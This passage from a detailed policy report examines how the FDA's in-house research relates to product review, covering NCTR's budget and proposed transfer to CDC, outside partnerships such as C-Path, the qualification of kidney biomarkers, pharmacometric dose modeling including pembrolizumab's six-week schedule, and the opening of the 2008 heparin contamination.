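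The case for drift is strongest against long studies that nobody at a product center requested, on chemicals that nobody sells or eats. It is much weaker against work on contaminants and old chemicals, which have no applicant to test them, so the testing happens only if the government pays for it.

### Staff cuts and the proposed move to CDC

NCTR lost about a quarter of its staff in the spring of 2025, but published counts start from different totals. By early April, about 75 of its 285 government employees had lost their jobs or resigned, according to Arkansas Business' *Federal Layoffs Hit Arkansas FDA Lab, Leaving Research In Limbo*. Barnhouse wrote that the whole staff, including contractors and other researchers, had fallen from 500 to 375. Including these workers helps to explain why NCTR's headcount is so much larger than its budgeted staff. If 75 of 285 government employees left,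 210 remained, close to the 199 full-time equivalents in the 2026 budget.

The cuts fell mainly on staff in finance, human resources, communications and procurement. Most of the scientists kept their jobs, but they could no longer count on having someone to buy their materials. Barnhouse told Arkansas Business that researchers could continue only with what they already had. Long animal studies are especially vulnerable, because a gap in feed or chemicals can ruin an experiment that has been running for a year. The layoffs therefore made all of the center's research harder, whatever its value to reviewers, and did nothing to steer it toward more useful questions.

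The administration then proposed to move NCTR into CDC's planned center for chemicals and toxins. The FDA's *Fiscal Year 2027* budget request removes the $71.8 million that NCTR received for 2026. When HHS argued for the new center, it did not claim that NCTR's research had stopped helping reviewers.

The move could reduce drift or worsen it. NCTR's work on arsenic and BPA might fit well in a center devoted to chemicals. But CDC does not approve drugs, so its managers would have less reason to protect the projects that NCTR shares with CDER. FDA reviewers who wanted a study would have to ask another agency for it. If NCTR's problem is that it is too far from decision-makers, the move would put it further away.

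The same budget request includes money to develop alternatives to animal testing, in a $57 million package that also covers chemicals in food and artificial intelligence. NCTR already lists alternative models among the areas it is developing, so the FDA would give up some of the expertise it wants to build.

Congress is pressing the FDA in the same direction on animals. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* that the House spending bill would stop the agency from issuing guidance that recommends or requires tests in dogs. In the accompanying report, the committee also tells the FDA to limit new animal tests to cases where scientists need to compare another method against animals and no other data will do. Such reports don't have the force of law, but if the FDA follows this one, a center that kept running traditional rodent studies would drift from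 the agency's methods. Comparison studies, which the report would still allow, would suit NCTR better because it has both the animals and the newer models.

The House has so far not agreed to move NCTR to CDC. In May 2026, its appropriations committee sent to the floor a bill that would keep the center in the FDA's budget, with $69.5 million, about 3 percent less than in 2026. The bill would also give NCTR its own budget line, and the FDA would need approval from both chambers' appropriations committees to shift that money to another activity. The House passed the bill with amendments on June 4, by 213 votes to 210, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

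The Senate has taken longer. Its appropriations committee postponed a session planned for the same day and did not release its own version until November 10, a date based on ExecutiveGov's *Senate Panel Issues $173B FY27 Military Construction-VA Bill* and The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* together. A week later, Neenan (2026) reported in *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027* that government funding would run out on December 11 and that Congress might pass another temporary measure instead of finishing the bills. Congress will have neither approved the move nor ruled it out until the two chambers agree on a final text.

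## The case for having the research done outside the agency

The FDA could address drift by choosing the research questions and leaving the experiments to others. Its reviewers see every company's failures, including details that companies seldom publish, so they don't need to run a laboratory to work out which tests are missing. Universities, companies and consortia (groups of organizations that pool their work) can then develop those tests.

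Much of this case comes from the FDA's *Innovation or Stagnation* (2004), the report that launched its Critical Path Initiative. The agency uses "critical path" to mean the steps between choosing a promising product and bringing it to market.

### Why new drugs were failing

In 2004 the FDA was worried that applications for new kinds of drugs and biologics had been slowing since 2000, even though spending on research was rising. A drug entering its first human trials had an estimated 8 percent chance of reaching the market, down from about 14 percent historically. A company therefore needed 12 or 13 candidates for each success, up from about seven.

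The FDA concluded that scientists had become much better at discovering candidate drugs but not at predicting which ones would be safe and effective. Most of the safety tests were decades old. One company estimated that liver toxicity alone had cost it more than $2 billion in failed trials over ten years. The agency called for better tests, which would let companies drop bad candidates sooner, and rejected lowering its safety standards.

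In *The FDA Critical Path Initiative and Its Influence on New Drug Development* (2008), Janet Woodcock and Raymond Woosley wrote that nobody had built these tests because "no one is charged" with doing so. NIH pays for basic biology, and universities follow its lead. Companies concentrate on their own products, and the FDA had neither the duty nor the budget to build the tests. Woodcock directed the initiative and Woosley ran an institute set up to carry it out, so both had reasons to favor this explanation. They acknowledged that other people blamed the slowdown on immature technology, business decisions or the FDA's own requirements. But the case for better tests doesn't depend on who was right, because a kidney test that misses early damage is worth replacing whatever caused the slowdown.

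A mammography trial shows how the FDA can plan research that others carry out. Testing whether digital mammography was more accurate than film would take about 40,000 patients, more than any one company could manage. The FDA proposed that four companies each study 10,000 patients under a common protocol and pool the results. The National Cancer Institute agreed to conduct the study and shared the cost with the companies. The FDA contributed the design, which required statisticians and people who knew the devices, but no laboratory.

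The FDA did not go so far as to propose giving up its own laboratories, however. In the same report, it credited them with refining methods for showing that manufacturers had cleared virus-like particles from cell cultures, a safety concern with early antibody drugs.

### The list of 76 projects and the bodies that followed

In 2006 the FDA published a list of 76 research projects and gave the highest priority to new biomarkers. A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as a protein that appears in urine when the kidneys are injured. The list also covered trial design, computer models of disease and manufacturing. The FDA's *Critical Path Opportunities Initiated During 2006* describes more than 40 collaborations and research activities from the first year.

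The FDA needed partners to pay for this research as well as do it, because it had little money for the work. The initiative had no funding until 2006, when it received an outside grant of $750,000, according to presentation slides from the National Academies' *Building a National Framework for the Establishment of Regulatory Science*. Its funding peaked at $13.5 million in 2008, the first year Congress paid for it directly, according to the FDA's *Critical Path Initiative 2009*. Divided evenly, that would have given each of the 76 projects less than $180,000.

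The FDA, the University of Arizona and the research company SRI International agreed to create the first partner, the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit in Tucson, Arizona. It started work in 2005 with a promise of $10 million over five years from local governments and Arizona foundations. It took no money from the companies the FDA regulates, so that agency scientists could take part without a conflict of interest.

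C-Path took on a project only if someone inside the FDA championed it, at least two companies were willing to work on it together, and the money came from a source without a commercial interest. Requiring an FDA champion is a sensible protection against drift because it ensures that somebody at the agency wants the answer, an assurance that NCTR's joint protocols with CDER don't offer.

Congress then created the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a separate nonprofit that can identify gaps in regulatory science and award grants to fill them. Private donors were to pay for its projects. The law required the FDA to transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year for administration, but the transfer was on hold when the National Academies' speakers described the foundation. The FDA must also tell Congress each year how it has used the foundation's results in reviewing products. A critic would need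 this kind of information to measure drift at NCTR.

In 2011 the FDA added Centers of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation, partnerships with universities for research and training. A year later it began using broad agency announcements to invite outside scientists to compete for research contracts. Advisers to the FDA had warned in 2007 that the agency's science was too weak for its mission. In the Science Board's *Mission Possible* (2015), they praised the agency's progress but wanted it to seek partners more assertively.

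### Plans without targets

The FDA also began writing agency-wide plans for regulatory science. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checked whether it was possible to tell if the plans were working. GAO's *Medical Product Oversight* (2016) covers the 2011 and 2013 plans, and GAO has since published notes on what the FDA did in response.

| Plan | Priorities | Measure of success | GAO's assessment |
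|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Seven areas for medical products, including toxicology, manufacturing and emerging technologies, plus food safety | Strategies such as developing models to predict bad reactions | No targets or deadlines |
| 2013 | The same areas, plus the safety of global supply | Counts and descriptions of activities such as staff training | No targets; the later progress report tied only four of 11 measures to a priority |
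| Since 2021 | 22 areas that involve several centers, such as artificial intelligence and alternative methods | A list of expected outcomes, with some goals set by individual centers | Still no agency-wide outcome goals, but enough progress to close the recommendation |

FDA officials told GAO that the priorities were broad, that the science kept changing and that people could take years to adopt a discovery. These are good reasons not to promise a particular finding by a particular date, but they don't explain why most centers worked out which priority each project served only after GAO asked. The FDA has tracked research spending by priority since 2021.

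The audit also found that the FDA committed about $507 million to 1,279 regulatory science projects from fiscal year 2010 to 2014, and that 80 percent of the money went to projects led by its own researchers. NCTR alone accounted for about $200 million. The total excludes what partners spent themselves, so it understates the amount of outside work. But the FDA was still spending mostly on in-house research a decade after it had called for collaboration.

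GAO also looked at what 17 of the projects had achieved. The FDA reported that five had changed how it reviewed products and five had affected guidance or regulations. One NCTR project, for example, produced a knowledge base on liver toxicity that the center used to advise CDER's reviewers. But these were the FDA's own accounts, and the sample was skewed toward successful projects. GAO chose eight projects because they were the best funded and took the other nine from a list of completed projects for which the FDA had already reported achievements.

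### From rat kidneys to an accepted test

The kidney biomarkers that the FDA accepted in 2008 show how outside research can work. Doctors usually look for kidney damage by measuring creatinine and urea nitrogen, two waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail to remove them. Creatinine rises slowly even after a severe injury. Pathologists can see the damage earlier by examining slices of a dead animal's kidney under a microscope. They can rarely examine kidney tissue in human trials, so a urine test that gave matching results would be very useful.

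Scientists at Merck and Novartis identified and tested the new markers, then shared their findings with the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, a C-Path group of 16 drug companies, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. In the consortium, a second company repeats experiments on the most promising methods. The companies supplied the laboratories and staff, and C-Path's funding from Arizona paid for coordination. Scientists from the FDA and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), attended meetings as advisers.

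The consortium then applied for qualification, a formal decision that companies can rely on a tool for a stated purpose. In *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, Sauer, Walker and Porter (2015) compare the stated purpose, called the "context of use," to a drug's label. The applicant first consults the agency about the evidence needed, then submits the data for review.

To judge the application, FDA staff had to understand how pathologists had classified the kidney damage, how the laboratories had handled their samples and whether each marker added anything to the standard blood tests. The contents of the FDA's *BQRT Review of PSTC Nephrotoxicity Biomarkers* include all three subjects. The staff also had to assess how well the markers separated injured rats from healthy ones, which depends on two quantities:

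sensitivity = injured rats that test positive / all injured rats

specificity = uninjured rats that test negative / all uninjured rats

A lower cutoff for a positive result catches more injured rats but also flags more uninjured ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off at every cutoff. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen injured rat has a higher reading than a randomly chosen uninjured one. An area of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance, and an area of 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

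It is difficult to decide which rats are uninjured. Some rats that receive a toxic drug have a raised marker but a kidney that looks normal under the microscope. The marker may be wrong, or it may have detected damage before the pathologist could. Suppose that 48 of 50 untreated rats test negative, as do 10 of 20 treated rats with normal-looking kidneys. If analysts leave out the 20 treated rats, specificity is 48/50, or 96 percent. If they count them as uninjured, it falls to 58/70, or 83 percent. A reviewer who did not know enough toxicology to ask about those 20 rats could accept the higher figure without realizing that it depended on leaving them out.

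In its letter of reply, *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* (2008), the FDA accepted seven urinary markers for voluntary use in rat studies, alongside the standard tests. Four were for damage to the kidney's tubules, and the other three were for damage to its filters or trouble reabsorbing what the filters let through. The agency did not qualify any of them for routine monitoring of patients, and it asked for more studies of how marker levels change as an injury develops and heals.

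Acceptance for use in people took another decade. In 2018 the FDA qualified a panel of six markers for detecting tubule injury in healthy volunteers in early trials, according to *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury*. Three of the six had been on the 2008 list. C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* describes the panel as the first safety biomarker the FDA had qualified for human trials. A consortium can spread the cost of developing such a test, but it won't necessarily develop one faster than a government laboratory would.

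Europe's experience has been similar. The EMA handled 77 biomarker procedures between 2008 and 2020, and nine ended in a formal qualification opinion, according to *Biomarkers in Medicines Development*. Applicants often wanted only advice, so these figures don't give a success rate. But the FDA had in mind a shared toolkit, and three of the nine opinions concerned markers that one company wanted for trials of its own Alzheimer's drug.

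### Judging work the agency did not do

The FDA already judges clinical trials that it does not run, which suggests that it may be able to judge a biomarker too. But reviewers have long experience with clinical trials and much less with a new kind of test, and a mistake about a widely used safety test affects every product that relies on it, not just one drug.

The 2008 letter is good evidence that FDA staff could evaluate outside work closely, since they identified specific gaps in the data. It is weaker evidence that an agency without laboratories could have done the same, because the FDA had laboratory toxicologists throughout this period and it is unclear from the letter how much the reviewers relied on their knowledge.

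Careful reading also has limits when the data are bad. In 2016 EMA issued a letter of support for new measures of liver injury. Such a letter encourages researchers to study a promising marker but stops short of qualifying it. EMA withdrew the letter in 2019 because of misconduct at one of the partner research centers, according to *Diagnostic Biomarkers in Liver Injury by Drugs, Herbs, and Alcohol*. A regulator with a laboratory could rerun some of the tests before endorsing a marker. It could also pay an unconnected university to rerun them, if it had someone who knew which tests to repeat.

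By 2015 an FDA grant and contributions from 18 companies were paying for the safety consortium. The companies gave membership fees and work in kind, so the consortium no longer had the financial independence from industry that C-Path's founders had wanted. Sauer and colleagues, who worked there, rightly argued that companies, regulators and the public all gain from a good biomarker, but some of them lose more than others from a bad one.

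Under one proposed use of muscle-injury markers, if the marker did not change, a company could be more confident about raising the dose, possibly beyond the level that had proved harmless in animals. Companies would lose time and promising drugs if the marker gave false alarms, but if it missed injuries, trials would continue while volunteers were harmed. Repeating the experiments at a second company protects against one company's carelessness or bias, but not against an interest that all the companies share.

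The FDA can have a stake too. Woodcock directed the Critical Path Initiative and signed the letter accepting its first kidney markers. The limits in that letter suggest her staff did not approve the project simply to make the initiative look successful, but an agency that helps plan a test will find it harder to reject the result.

The more serious weakness is in the choice of projects. C-Path's rule that two companies must want to take part works well for a kidney test that would save them all money, but it would exclude a test that might reveal a contaminant in products they already sell. It would probably also have excluded CBER's baboon experiments on whooping cough vaccines. The FDA could pay a university to do such work, but then it would need its own research budget and staff able to supervise the contract.

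### Where the three positions part

The two sides first disagree about whether reviewers need to run experiments themselves, as CBER's defenders believe, or can learn enough by advising on other people's projects and examining the data closely. Critics who worry that the labs' research drifts away from the products under review think bench work helps only if it resembles what companies are submitting.

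Supporters and opponents of outside research also disagree about who should look for hazards that companies have missed. Supporters expect a university or contractor to find them as well as a government laboratory would, if the FDA knows what to ask.

It is harder to decide whether shared standards should be developed inside or outside the agency. Competing companies may trust a reference material more if it comes from a regulator with nothing to sell, but critics doubt that a government laboratory can keep pace with the methods those companies use. Both arrangements also need steady funding, which is at risk when Congress revisits an in-house laboratory's budget each year or when members leave a consortium because the research no longer suits them.

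## Does doing science in-house improve review?

The FDA has never taken laboratories away from some reviewers to see whether their reviews got worse. The closest it came was in 2003, when it moved most therapeutic proteins from CBER, where many reviewers run laboratories, to CDER, where few did. If bench work makes reviews better or faster, reviews of those proteins might have become worse or slower after the move. There is also evidence on in-house research done without a laboratory. CDER employs modelers who reanalyze the data that companies submit, and FDA scientists have published surveys of how much this work changed the agency's decisions.

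### The 2003 transfer

Lester Crawford, then the FDA's deputy commissioner, announced the plan in September 2002. According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2002), he told staff that he had spent most of a year looking for ways to improve reviews, and that moving some products made more sense than merging the two centers. The FDA's official reason was that closer work between the centers would make its actions more efficient and consistent (*Drug and Biological Product Consolidation*, 2003).

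Companies had a more specific complaint. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, they said that CBER took much longer than CDER to approve standard new therapies and too often failed to approve them in the first review cycle. A cycle ends when the FDA either approves a product or sends the company a list of what is missing, and the company's answer starts another cycle. Members of Congress raised similar concerns at a June 2002 hearing about Erbitux, a colorectal cancer drug from ImClone. They criticized CBER for letting the company apply based on what looked like an inadequate development program.

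Before the transfer, CBER had more bench scientists on its review teams but a reputation for slower reviews. Research may not have been the cause, because CBER's products were also harder to characterize. But having researcher-reviewers had evidently not been enough to make its reviews fast.

Some biotechnology executives said privately that they had only wanted CBER to be better managed, and worried that reviewers at CDER would not fully understand the science. A former CBER division director warned HHS that reviews could take longer because CDER would put less emphasis on staff research, according to Pink Sheet's *CBER/CDER Reorganization Will Lengthen Reviews, Ex-FDAer Warns HHS* (2002). This is plausible, since a reviewer who has never purified a protein may need more rounds of questions to work out whether a change in the process matters. But a reviewer with a laboratory also has less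 time for applications, so staff research could make reviews either faster or slower.

The transfer covered only some of CBER's products. CDER took over monoclonal antibodies (identical copies of a single antibody), interferons, enzymes such as those that dissolve blood clots, and most growth factors, according to the FDA's *Transfer of Therapeutic Products to the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*. CBER kept vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies. The case for bench reviewers is strongest for the products CBER kept. By 2002, companies could already make many therapeutic proteins reliably if they followed established controls.

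The transfer is a poor test because the laboratories moved too. CBER's Division of Therapeutic Proteins and Division of Monoclonal Antibodies, which both did bench research, went to CDER along with the products and became part of a new Office of Biotechnology Products. The division that reviewed clinical trials went to CDER's Office of New Drugs. The FDA told companies that their assigned reviewers would stay the same in most cases.

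The move therefore changed the managers and the surrounding organization much more than it changed the people reviewing the files. CDER also kept combining research and review. More than a decade later, the divisions of its biotechnology office still had "Review and Research" in their names. Because the laboratories moved too, the transfer can't show what bench work contributes to review.

There seems to be no published comparison of review times for these products before and after the move, so it is unclear whether the former director's prediction came true. Even good figures would be hard to interpret. The FDA approved so few new therapeutic proteins a year that one troubled application could change the average. Other measures to streamline reviews, which the agency and industry had agreed on in May 2002, also took effect at about the same time.

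Review time may also be the wrong thing to measure. Under its agreement with industry, the FDA aimed to finish most standard reviews in ten months and priority reviews in six, whichever center did them. Reviewers who know less about a product will probably still meet the deadline, but they may send more applications back for another cycle or miss a problem that a more knowledgeable reviewer would have caught.

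Erbitux shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the reviewing center from other changes. The FDA refused to accept ImClone's application at the end of 2001, when CBER was responsible for the drug, and approved the drug in February 2004, when CDER was. The change of center may not explain the different outcome, because a larger European trial had supplied much better evidence in the meantime and many of the FDA staff were the same.

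### Choosing a dose with a model

The evidence on modeling is more direct. *Impact of Pharmacometric Analyses on New Drug Approval and Labelling Decisions* (Lee, Garnett and colleagues, 2011) defines pharmacometrics as "a science that quantifies drug, disease and trial information." In practice, pharmacometricians model how a patient's dose affects the concentration of drug in the blood, known as exposure, and how exposure affects benefits and side effects.

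A common equation for the second step is the Emax model:

E = E0 + Emax × C / (EC50 + C)

*E* is the effect and *C* is the concentration. *E0* is the effect without the drug, *Emax* is the most the drug can add, and *EC50* is the concentration that produces half that maximum. Each increase in concentration adds less than the one before.

In an invented example, blood pressure falls by 2 mmHg on placebo, and a drug can lower it by up to 12 mmHg more. The drug's EC50 is 50 nanograms per milliliter (ng/mL), and each milligram of the daily dose adds 1 ng/mL to the average concentration. The drug causes dizziness in 2 percent of patients, plus 0.04 percentage points for every ng/mL.

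| Daily dose | Average concentration | Fall in blood pressure | Patients with dizziness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 50 ng/mL | 8.0 mmHg | 4% |
| 100 mg | 100 ng/mL | 10.0 mmHg | 6% |
| 200 mg | 200 ng/mL | 11.6 mmHg | 10% |
| 400 mg | 400 ng/mL | 12.7 mmHg | 18% |

Raising the dose from 50 to 100 mg lowers blood pressure by another 2 mmHg and makes two more patients in every 100 dizzy, while raising it from 200 to 400 mg lowers it by only about 1 mmHg more and makes eight more dizzy. Most doctors would probably start at 100 mg. A reviewer can also use the model to choose a dose for patients whose kidneys remove the drug half as fast as usual. These patients have twice the usual concentration on any dose, so 50 mg gives them the exposure that other patients get from 100 mg, and the reviewer can recommend it without a separate trial of that dose.

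### Working from raw data

CDER's modelers have the records for each patient, so they can fit their own model and check whether the company's conclusion depends on a questionable assumption or on which patients it left out. Someone with only the company's written report could not do this. Lee and colleagues noted that the FDA's modelers did independent analyses even when the company had not done any.

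Suppose the blood pressure company tested only placebo, 200 mg and 400 mg. Both doses beat placebo, and a report could say so accurately without mentioning that 100 mg might be a better choice. A modeler can estimate the effect at 100 mg, but the estimate will be uncertain because both tested doses are on the flat part of the curve. If the measured fall in blood pressure at each dose is off by just 0.3 mmHg, the estimate of EC50 could be from about 20 to nearly 90 ng/mL.

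Data from other companies can reduce this uncertainty. Suppose rival drugs that work the same way all level off at an added 12 mmHg. If the modeler assumes that this drug does too, the 200 mg result alone puts EC50 between about 42 and 58, even with the same error. A company does not normally have its rivals' patient records, but the FDA often does. For example, FDA scientists have pooled data from lung cancer trials to study how early tumor shrinkage relates to survival.

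With the antidepressant citalopram, for example, FDA modelers estimated the effect of a dose that a trial did not include. High doses lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. A study had measured an increase of about 8.5 milliseconds at 20 mg a day and about 18.5 milliseconds at 60 mg, but had no measurement at 40 mg. The modelers used the relation between blood concentration and QT interval to estimate an increase of 12.6 milliseconds at 40 mg. Jadhav (2011), an FDA modeler, listed this analysis among his group's achievements in slides for a European workshop because it helped the agency limit the dose to 40 mg. He also mentioned dosing recommendations for children that the group derived without testing those doses in children.

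### The FDA's surveys of its own influence

The FDA's first survey covered applications submitted from 2000 to 2004 to its divisions for heart and kidney, cancer, and nervous system drugs. *Impact of pharmacometrics on drug approval and labeling decisions* (Bhattaram, Booth and colleagues, 2005) reported that 42 of about 244 applications had involved a pharmacometric review. The FDA's clinical pharmacologists ranked how much each review had mattered. A review counted as pivotal if the agency would have decided differently without it, and as supportive if it only backed up a decision that rested on other evidence.

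More than half of the modelers' 42 reviews were pivotal to at least one decision on approval or labeling. Fourteen were pivotal to decisions related to approval. Six of these reduced the need for trials, letting companies seek approval with less evidence, but five identified a need for more trials.

Lee and colleagues extended the survey to 198 submissions from 2000 to 2008. About two-thirds of the pharmacometric reviews contributed to approval decisions, and about two-thirds contributed to labeling decisions. The number of reviews rose sharply during the period. Some reviews supported doses that nobody had tested directly in a trial, and others helped the FDA accept a single main trial as enough evidence that a drug worked.

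The obvious objection is that the FDA was assessing its own work. The modelers Jogarao Gobburu, Venkatesh Bhattaram and Yaning Wang helped write both surveys, and their colleagues ranked the reviews in the first. It is also hard to know what the agency would have decided without a review it had already read. A clinical pharmacologist who worked closely with a modeler may remember that modeler's contribution more clearly than a statistician's.

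The percentages also apply only to applications that had a pharmacometric review, and staff presumably asked for one when the dose was in doubt. In the first survey, 17 percent of applications had one. If just over half of these reviews were pivotal, modeling changed a decision for roughly one in ten of all applications, which is still a lot for a small group of specialists.

Outsiders can check some of this influence because the FDA publishes many of its reviews. *A survey of new oncology drug approvals in the USA* used these reviews to study cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and early 2015. It looked at how reviewers had answered a standard question about whether the company's dose fit the known relation between dose, concentration and response, and at whether the FDA had asked the company to study other doses after approval. A request for another study is easier to verify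 than a colleague's opinion that a review was pivotal, although it doesn't show that the reviewer was right.

### Pembrolizumab every six weeks

A model is easier to check if patients later take the dose it supported. Pembrolizumab, which Merck sells as Keytruda, blocks PD-1, a protein on immune cells that tumors exploit to avoid attack. Patients originally received an infusion every three weeks. Merck wanted to offer double the dose every six weeks, which would save patients and hospitals many visits.

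The average concentration of a drug at steady state depends on the dose, the time between doses and clearance, which is how quickly the body removes the drug:

average concentration = dose / (clearance × time between doses)

Giving 400 mg every six weeks produces the same average concentration as 200 mg every three weeks, but the concentration rises higher after each infusion and falls lower before the next. Merck had to show that the lower troughs would not let tumors grow and that the higher peaks would not cause more harm. It simulated the new schedule with a model based on data from 2,993 patients in five trials. The predicted exposure was similar to that of the existing schedules, and the predicted peaks were below those of patients who had received much higher doses in earlier trials.

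European regulators accepted the six-week dosing schedule for Merck's Keytruda in March 2019. The FDA rejected it in February 2020, when the application rested on modeling and simulation, according to BioSpace's *FDA Rejects Merck's 6-Week Dosing Schedule for Keytruda*. Merck soon applied again, arguing that the pandemic made it especially important for cancer patients to visit the hospital less often.

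The FDA approved the schedule on April 28, 2020, more than five months before its deadline. By then it also had early results from patients with advanced melanoma who were receiving the drug every six weeks. Tumors had shrunk substantially in 39 percent of the first 44 patients, according to the FDA (2020), though with so few patients the true rate could plausibly have been between 24 and 55 percent. The agency granted accelerated approval, so it could still require a trial to confirm the benefit.

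The trial went on to treat 101 patients. Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2024), in *Pembrolizumab 400 mg every 6 weeks as first-line therapy for advanced melanoma*, reported that concentrations of the drug in patients' blood fell within the range the model had predicted. Tumors shrank substantially in 50.5 percent of patients. The trial had no comparison group on the three-week schedule, so it could not show that the two schedules were equally effective. Several of the authors worked for Merck.

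The troughs show how much a reviewer's choice of comparison can matter. At steady state they were about 22 percent lower than with 200 mg every three weeks, but about 4 percent higher than with the older dose of 2 mg per kilogram. *Pharmacokinetic-Based Criteria for Supporting Alternative Dosing Regimens* (2022), the FDA's later guidance for the same class of drugs, recommends that a company compare a new schedule with the one used to establish the drug's efficacy in the trials behind its original approval. For pembrolizumab, that was 2 mg per kilogram.

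A 22 percent drop in the trough may not matter much. If the trough is ten times EC50, the drug's effect under the Emax model is 91 percent of its maximum, and lowering the trough by 22 percent reduces the effect only to 89 percent. In Merck's earlier trials, patients had done about equally well across at least a fivefold range of doses, which gave some reason to think the drug was on this flat part of the curve.

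The FDA's role in this decision was to judge how far to trust a model that Merck had built, not to discover something through its own research. That judgment required people who could have built such a model themselves. It is harder to tell whether the agency was right to wait for patient data. The later results agreed with the model, but the FDA couldn't have known that in February. The extra evidence came from a trial that was already running, so the wait lasted about ten weeks.

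### Meetings and rules for models in 2026

Companies can now ask the FDA about a model before they rely on it. The agency calls the use of such models to plan trials and support decisions "model-informed drug development." Companies selected for the FDA's *Model-Informed Drug Development Paired Meeting Program* get two meetings on the same problem. The second is within about 60 days of the FDA receiving the company's background package. The agency gives priority to questions about choosing a dose, simulating a trial or predicting a safety problem.

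The program is small. The FDA expects to accept one or two requests a quarter, or more if it has the resources, whereas it promised two to four in its *Model-Informed Drug Development Pilot Program*. An agency official said the program could handle more requests but would need funding, according to Citeline's *Model-Informed Drug Development Program Could Handle More Requests*. Companies can apply until June 1, 2027, shortly before the current user-fee agreement expires. A meeting can end in agreement on a model for one drug, but it is unlikely to qualify the model for general use in the way the FDA qualified the kidney markers.

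An international guideline now also covers how to judge models. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical requirements, adopted it in January 2026, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *ICH adopts M15 guideline on model-informed drug development*. The FDA issued it in June as *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026). Like other FDA guidance, it is not binding.

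M15 asks companies to state the question that the model will answer and to rate the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high. Influence is how much weight the model carries compared with other evidence. Consequence covers how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. Together, the two ratings determine model risk, and a riskier model needs more thorough checking. A company must also explain how far its approach departs from what regulators normally expect.

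Merck's first application for the six-week schedule would presumably have rated high on model influence, since under M15 a model generally gets that rating when it is the only support for a decision. The data from the 44 patients might have lowered the rating to medium. The consequence of a wrong decision is harder to rate. An ineffective dose of a cancer drug could shorten a patient's life, but the flat relation between dose and response made that less likely.

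Companies propose these ratings themselves, so the FDA needs someone who can tell when a company has understated the risk. M15 also recommends that companies submit the data and computer code behind a model or have them available for regulators. The FDA could do little with these files without modelers, who can rerun the analysis with a different assumption. This is often the quickest way to find out how much the answer depends on that assumption.

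### Analysis without a bench

CDER's modelers develop methods and also use them to review applications, so they are researcher-reviewers of a sort. The evidence that they affect decisions is better than the evidence for CBER's bench scientists, because it includes both a count of reviews and particular doses that the FDA allowed or limited. But it lacks a comparison with similar applications that no modeler reviewed, so it cannot show how many of those decisions the modelers improved.

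Modeling is also somewhat protected against drift, because modelers work with the data that companies are submitting now, which a toxicologist in Arkansas may never see. This work is harder to contract out than an animal study, because a university can dose rats as well as the FDA can but can't freely combine the confidential patient records of competing companies.

None of this shows that reviewers need to run laboratories, because a regulator could employ excellent modelers and send all its samples to a contractor. But modelers can analyze only what someone has measured. Reanalyzing the blood pressure data, for example, would not reveal a contaminant like the flagellin that CBER scientists found with their engineered cells.

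A faulty laboratory test can also mislead a good modeler. Suppose that the test for the blood pressure drug also picks up a harmless breakdown product that builds up in patients with weak kidneys. The test would show twice the normal concentration of the drug in these patients when the true concentration was normal. A modeler would recommend halving their dose, and they would get too little of the drug. The FDA could not find the mistake by rerunning the company's code, because the mistake is in the blood test. Someone would have to measure the samples another way.

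## The heparin contamination of 2008

In early 2008 the FDA needed another way to test heparin, a common blood thinner, because batches that had passed the official tests were making patients ill. Within weeks the agency's chemists could tell suspect batches from clean ones, but they needed outside scientists to identify the contaminant.

### A drug from pig intestines

Doctors have used heparin since 1935 to prevent blood clots, for example during heart surgery and dialysis. It is a mixture of long sugar chains that carry many sulfate groups. The chains vary in length and in the position of their sulfates, so chemists can't check a sample against a single structure.

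Manufacturers extract heparin from the lining of pig intestines. They draw it into water, capture it, wash it out with salt, and purify and dry it (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016, *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis*). More than half of American heparin starts in China, where thousands of small farms process the intestines in village workshops. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010) explains that dealers called consolidators combine crude heparin from several workshops into one batch and sell it to refiners.

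Baxter Healthcare, which made about half of the heparin sold in the United States, bought its active ingredient from Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL). SPL had a plant in Wisconsin and another in Changzhou, China, which joined Baxter's supply chain in 2004. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Heparin* (2012), a pig disease had greatly reduced Chinese herds, and the cost of heparin more than doubled between May and November 2007. The shortage and higher cost created a financial incentive to dilute heparin with cheaper substances.

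The FDA believes that someone deliberately contaminated the heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS). Ordinary chondroitin sulfate is a cheap sugar chain that people take for arthritis. Adding more sulfate groups makes it behave like heparin. Janet Woodcock, then director of CDER, told reporters in March 2008 that the altered compound does not occur in nature and "appears to be heparin when subjected to standard tests," BioPharm International reported.

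The standard came from the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a private body whose drug standards have legal force. Its main test measured how strongly a sample slowed clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* points out that the test relied on the assumption that a contaminated sample would be weaker than a pure one. In a hypothetical example, pure heparin measures 180 units of activity per milligram and the standard requires at least 150. A batch with 20 percent inert filler measures 144 and fails. If the filler instead has 40 units of activity per milligram, the batch measures 152 and passes.

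### From the first reports to a new test

In late 2007, dialysis patients began to experience nausea, shortness of breath and drops in blood pressure, often within half an hour of receiving heparin. The FDA first heard about these reactions on January 4, 2008, and investigators initially suspected a medical device. On January 9 the CDC told the FDA that Baxter's heparin might be responsible, and on January 17 Baxter recalled nine lots.

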